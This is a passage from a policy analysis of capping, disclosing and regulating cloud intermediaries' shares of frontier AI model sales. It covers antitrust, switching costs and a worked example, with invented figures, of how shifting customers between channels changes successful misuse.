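The US government has moved from caps towards a threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule replaces worldwide licensing of advanced chips with more targeted controls, including the threshold for data centres that serve Chinese customers. National Law Review reports that the rule adds together data centres that share resources or workloads, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing one large job among several sites. A threshold for Claude sales could likewise add together the sales of affiliated resellers.

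### Disclosure

US accounting rules already make public companies report any customer that brings in 10% or more of their revenue. The rule is part of the standard on reporting by business segment (explained in EY, 2026) and is meant to warn investors who might lose money if the customer left. A company doesn't have to name the customer, so the two that each made up 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 remain anonymous.

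For safety purposes, the rule counts the wrong companies, because Anthropic's customer figures leave out the cloud providers. OpenAI's figures could one day leave out Azure too.

A better rule would cover every company that sells, bills for or operates a provider's models, and would require disclosure of both revenue and tokens. Both figures together would be hard to manipulate, because a contract that hides a cloud's revenue doesn't hide the tokens sold through it. The threshold for disclosure could be fairly low, since disclosure imposes little burden. Banks report to their supervisors all exposures of 10% of capital or more, plus their 20 largest exposures regardless of size.

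Providers might object that publishing the largest cloud's share of their sales would reveal how dependent they are on it. But AWS can already work out its own share by dividing its Claude sales by Anthropic's published revenue, while customers, regulators and rival clouds can't. Reporting the share to a regulator in confidence would meet the objection, though outsiders would still have to guess it.

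Disclosure would show whether a cap or a threshold would apply to anyone, and it would be odd to adopt either without knowing that. Disclosure alone would not shift any sales or make any cloud safer.

### No exclusive rights, and easier switching

The fourth design would apply regardless of an intermediary's share. It would forbid contracts like the one that tied OpenAI to Microsoft until April 2026 and require cloud providers to help customers leave.

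A cap would serve safety by making it cheaper for a provider to leave a cloud that refuses a safety measure. In the earlier example, a provider with $10 billion in revenue and a 60% margin sells 30% through one cloud. If half of those customers would follow it elsewhere, leaving would cost it $900 million a year. A 25% cap would reduce that to $750 million. If the share stayed at 30% but easier switching raised the number who would follow to three-quarters, leaving would cost $450 million, the same as with a 15% share and half following. Easier switching would lower the cost of leaving even if no customer actually moved.

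Europe has some of the necessary law. The Data Act covers switching between cloud companies and moving data between them (Tyagi). If the Commission designates AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, they will also face limits on locking customers in, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, wants Europe's planned cloud law to go further and ban some kinds of bundling and the fees for taking data out (OMI).

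Fees are only one of the obstacles customers face. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists others that the British competition authority found, including technical differences between clouds and staff who know only one cloud. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the authority that the technical differences were the biggest obstacle.

A cloud company can also keep much of the benefit of exclusivity without an exclusive contract. It can launch new products a month before its rivals, give discounts for committed spending, or work with the model provider to build features that no other cloud offers. A ban on exclusivity would have to cover these practices too, and customers like some of them.

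Easier switching also helps attackers. A customer that AWS has suspended could move to Google with its prompts, software and data intact. The duty to let customers move should therefore have an exception for accounts under investigation, and cloud providers would need a lawful way to warn each other.

Rules on conduct like these have more support than limits on size. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models what happens when a company that controls access to AI models also competes with the businesses that need them. After comparing several remedies, it concludes that duties on conduct preserve the incentive to innovate better than structural remedies do. It treats structural separation as a last resort because the company would lose the savings from running both businesses together. The paper supports conduct rules only indirectly here, because it studies unfair treatment of rivals, not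 misuse, and leaves competition among several model providers for later work.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a month, with 52 million arriving directly, 30 million through Cloud A, 12 million through Cloud B and 6 million through Cloud C. In every channel, 100 of every million requests are attempts at serious misuse. Of those 100, 10 succeed on the provider's own service, 15 on Cloud A, 20 on Clouds B and C, and 80 at weakly supervised resellers.

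Without a cap, 1,330 attempts succeed each month. A 25% cap moves 5 million requests off Cloud A. The table shows what happens if they all go to one place.

| Where the 5 million requests go | Largest intermediary | Sum of squared shares | Successful misuse per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no cap) | 30% | 1,080 | 1,330 |
| The provider's own service | 25% | 805 | 1,305 |
| Cloud B | 25% | 950 | 1,355 |
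| Five weak resellers with 1% each | 25% | 810 | 1,655 |

Concentration falls in all three cases. It falls by a quarter when the requests go to weak resellers, but successful misuse rises by a quarter. A regulator who watched only the shares would think this outcome was nearly as good as moving the customers to the provider.

The change in harm is

change = *q* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *q* is the number of requests that move, in millions, *r*₁ is the success rate per million in the old channel and *r*₂ is the average rate in the new ones. The cap lowers harm only if the customers move somewhere safer than the place they left.

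In practice, the customers would move to different channels. If most go to the provider and some to weak resellers, the gain disappears once the resellers get more than one-fourteenth of the moved requests, or about 360,000 a month. Cloud A is a fairly safe channel in this example, so moving customers off it gains little.

Now suppose that Cloud A refuses to run the provider's classifier, and 60 attempts per million requests succeed there. Without a cap, 2,680 attempts succeed each month. Moving 5 million requests to the provider reduces that total by 250, and moving them to Cloud B reduces it by 200. Moving them to weak resellers still adds 100. The resellers can now take up to 71% of the moved requests before the cap does harm. But persuading Cloud A to run the classifier would bring its rate back down to 15 and prevent 1,350 successes a month. That is over five times as many as the cap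 prevents in its best case, because the classifier would cover all 30 million of Cloud A's requests and the cap moves only 5 million.

The provider's own service isn't necessarily the safest place either. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a request through a cloud platform has to satisfy both the model provider's controls and the platform's. If the platform's controls catch things the provider misses, a customer who switches to a direct account loses that second check. If the rate were 20 successes per million requests on the provider's own service and 15 on Cloud A, moving the 5 million requests to the provider would add 25 successes a month.

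The example also assumes that customers who move attempt misuse as often as those who stay. Suppose instead that the 5 million requests contain half of Cloud A's 3,000 misuse attempts, because people planning misuse are the quickest to switch to a seller that doesn't check its customers. Sending those requests to weak resellers would then add 975 successful attempts a month, not 325. If the cap moved only banks and hospitals, the number of successful attempts would barely change, whichever seller they moved to.

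A cap does reduce the number of attempts that succeed at once when a large intermediary's checks fail, which these totals don't show. If Cloud A's checks failed for a month and its rate rose to 80, cutting its share from 30% to 25% would reduce successful attempts there from 2,400 to 2,000. That matters if many successes at once are much worse than the same number spread over a year. For example, hospitals might be able to cope with one attack at a time but not with ten.

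The cap might also make Cloud A more willing to cooperate, because the provider would lose less by leaving it. To offset the extra harm at the weak resellers in the table, Cloud A would have to lower its rate from 15 to 2. Losing a sixth of its sales seems unlikely to prompt a cut that large.

### Choice and computing capacity

A cap would affect customers first. If AWS had reached its limit, it might have to tell the Dutch insurer to wait or to buy Claude elsewhere. The insurer would still owe AWS the money it had promised to spend, and buying elsewhere would require a new security review.

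Counting by operator, as in the table of designs, would lessen this effect. The insurer could move from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic would run the model and the insurer would keep its log-in and invoice. The cap would then most affect customers who chose Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic. Many of these are regulated companies, which are probably among the least likely to misuse the model on purpose.

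*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, makes the broader objection that concentration figures may understate competition because AI companies keep entering the market and trying new business models. It also argues that the shift from training models to running them could help smaller clouds. If so, a cap would force a change that was coming anyway. There was little sign of that change by May 2026, when three clouds sold practically all the frontier model access that went through clouds.

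Pushing customers towards buying directly from providers could concentrate distribution among the providers instead. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues that providers already compete with the companies that build on their models and have a reason to hold them back. *AI Neutrality* (2026), which proposes neutrality duties for providers, describes how Anthropic restricted xAI's use of its models inside Cursor, blocking a customer of its customer. A safety team would want this power to stop someone misusing Claude through a coding tool, but a provider can also use it against a rival. A rule that increases direct sales would therefore probably need to limit the reasons a provider may cut customers off.

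Computing capacity would be a fairly small obstacle to a modest cap. Five per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.7 billion. Moving that business would have required about $250 million of computing power, at the first half's serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter alone. But if one cloud carried the full 48% of sales, a 25% cap would move 23 points and require over $1.1 billion of capacity, which Anthropic might not be able to find. A cap would need to be phased in slowly, or customers would lose access for a while.

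Counting by operator also helps here, because Anthropic could take over machines in Amazon's data centres instead of finding new ones. Amazon would have to agree to lease them, and it might charge more once it knew that Anthropic had no lawful alternative.

### Antitrust

A provider that limits one cloud's share on its own probably runs little antitrust risk, for the same reasons as with Anthropic's storage rule. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the same cap, they would be deciding together how much business each cloud could have, which looks a lot like dividing up a market. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A cap set by law would not require such an agreement, but it would still weaken competition. Once Cloud A reaches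 25%, it has no reason to cut its fee to win more customers, and Clouds B and C know that it can't take theirs.

Courts don't seem eager to limit a company's size. In September 2026, a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of online advertising refused to make it sell its ad exchange. She ordered it to let publishers export their data and to work with rival systems, under a monitor for six years, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). If a proven monopolist can keep its ad exchange, a cap on a cloud provider that has broken no law would almost certainly need new legislation. The export duty and the monitor resemble the second and fourth designs.

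### Shared standards

The strongest argument against limiting shares follows from the formula. If every channel stops misuse equally well, *r*₂ equals *r*₁, and moving customers between channels has no effect on misuse. Regulators could then ignore shares and focus on making all intermediaries apply the same measures.

A provider would still have to get a large cloud to accept the standard. All three clouds stored Fable traffic for 30 days, but they never agreed on who should review it. A provider that depends on one cloud for half its sales may have to accept a weaker version of a standard, and the other clouds may then ask for the same. A legal standard would keep a cloud from using its share of sales to bargain for weaker terms, provided the regulator can check compliance inside the cloud.

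Spreading customers over several clouds limits the damage when one cloud misconfigures a filter. But if every cloud runs the same classifier, a jailbreak that defeats it will work on all of them, whether the largest has 25% of the traffic or 48%.
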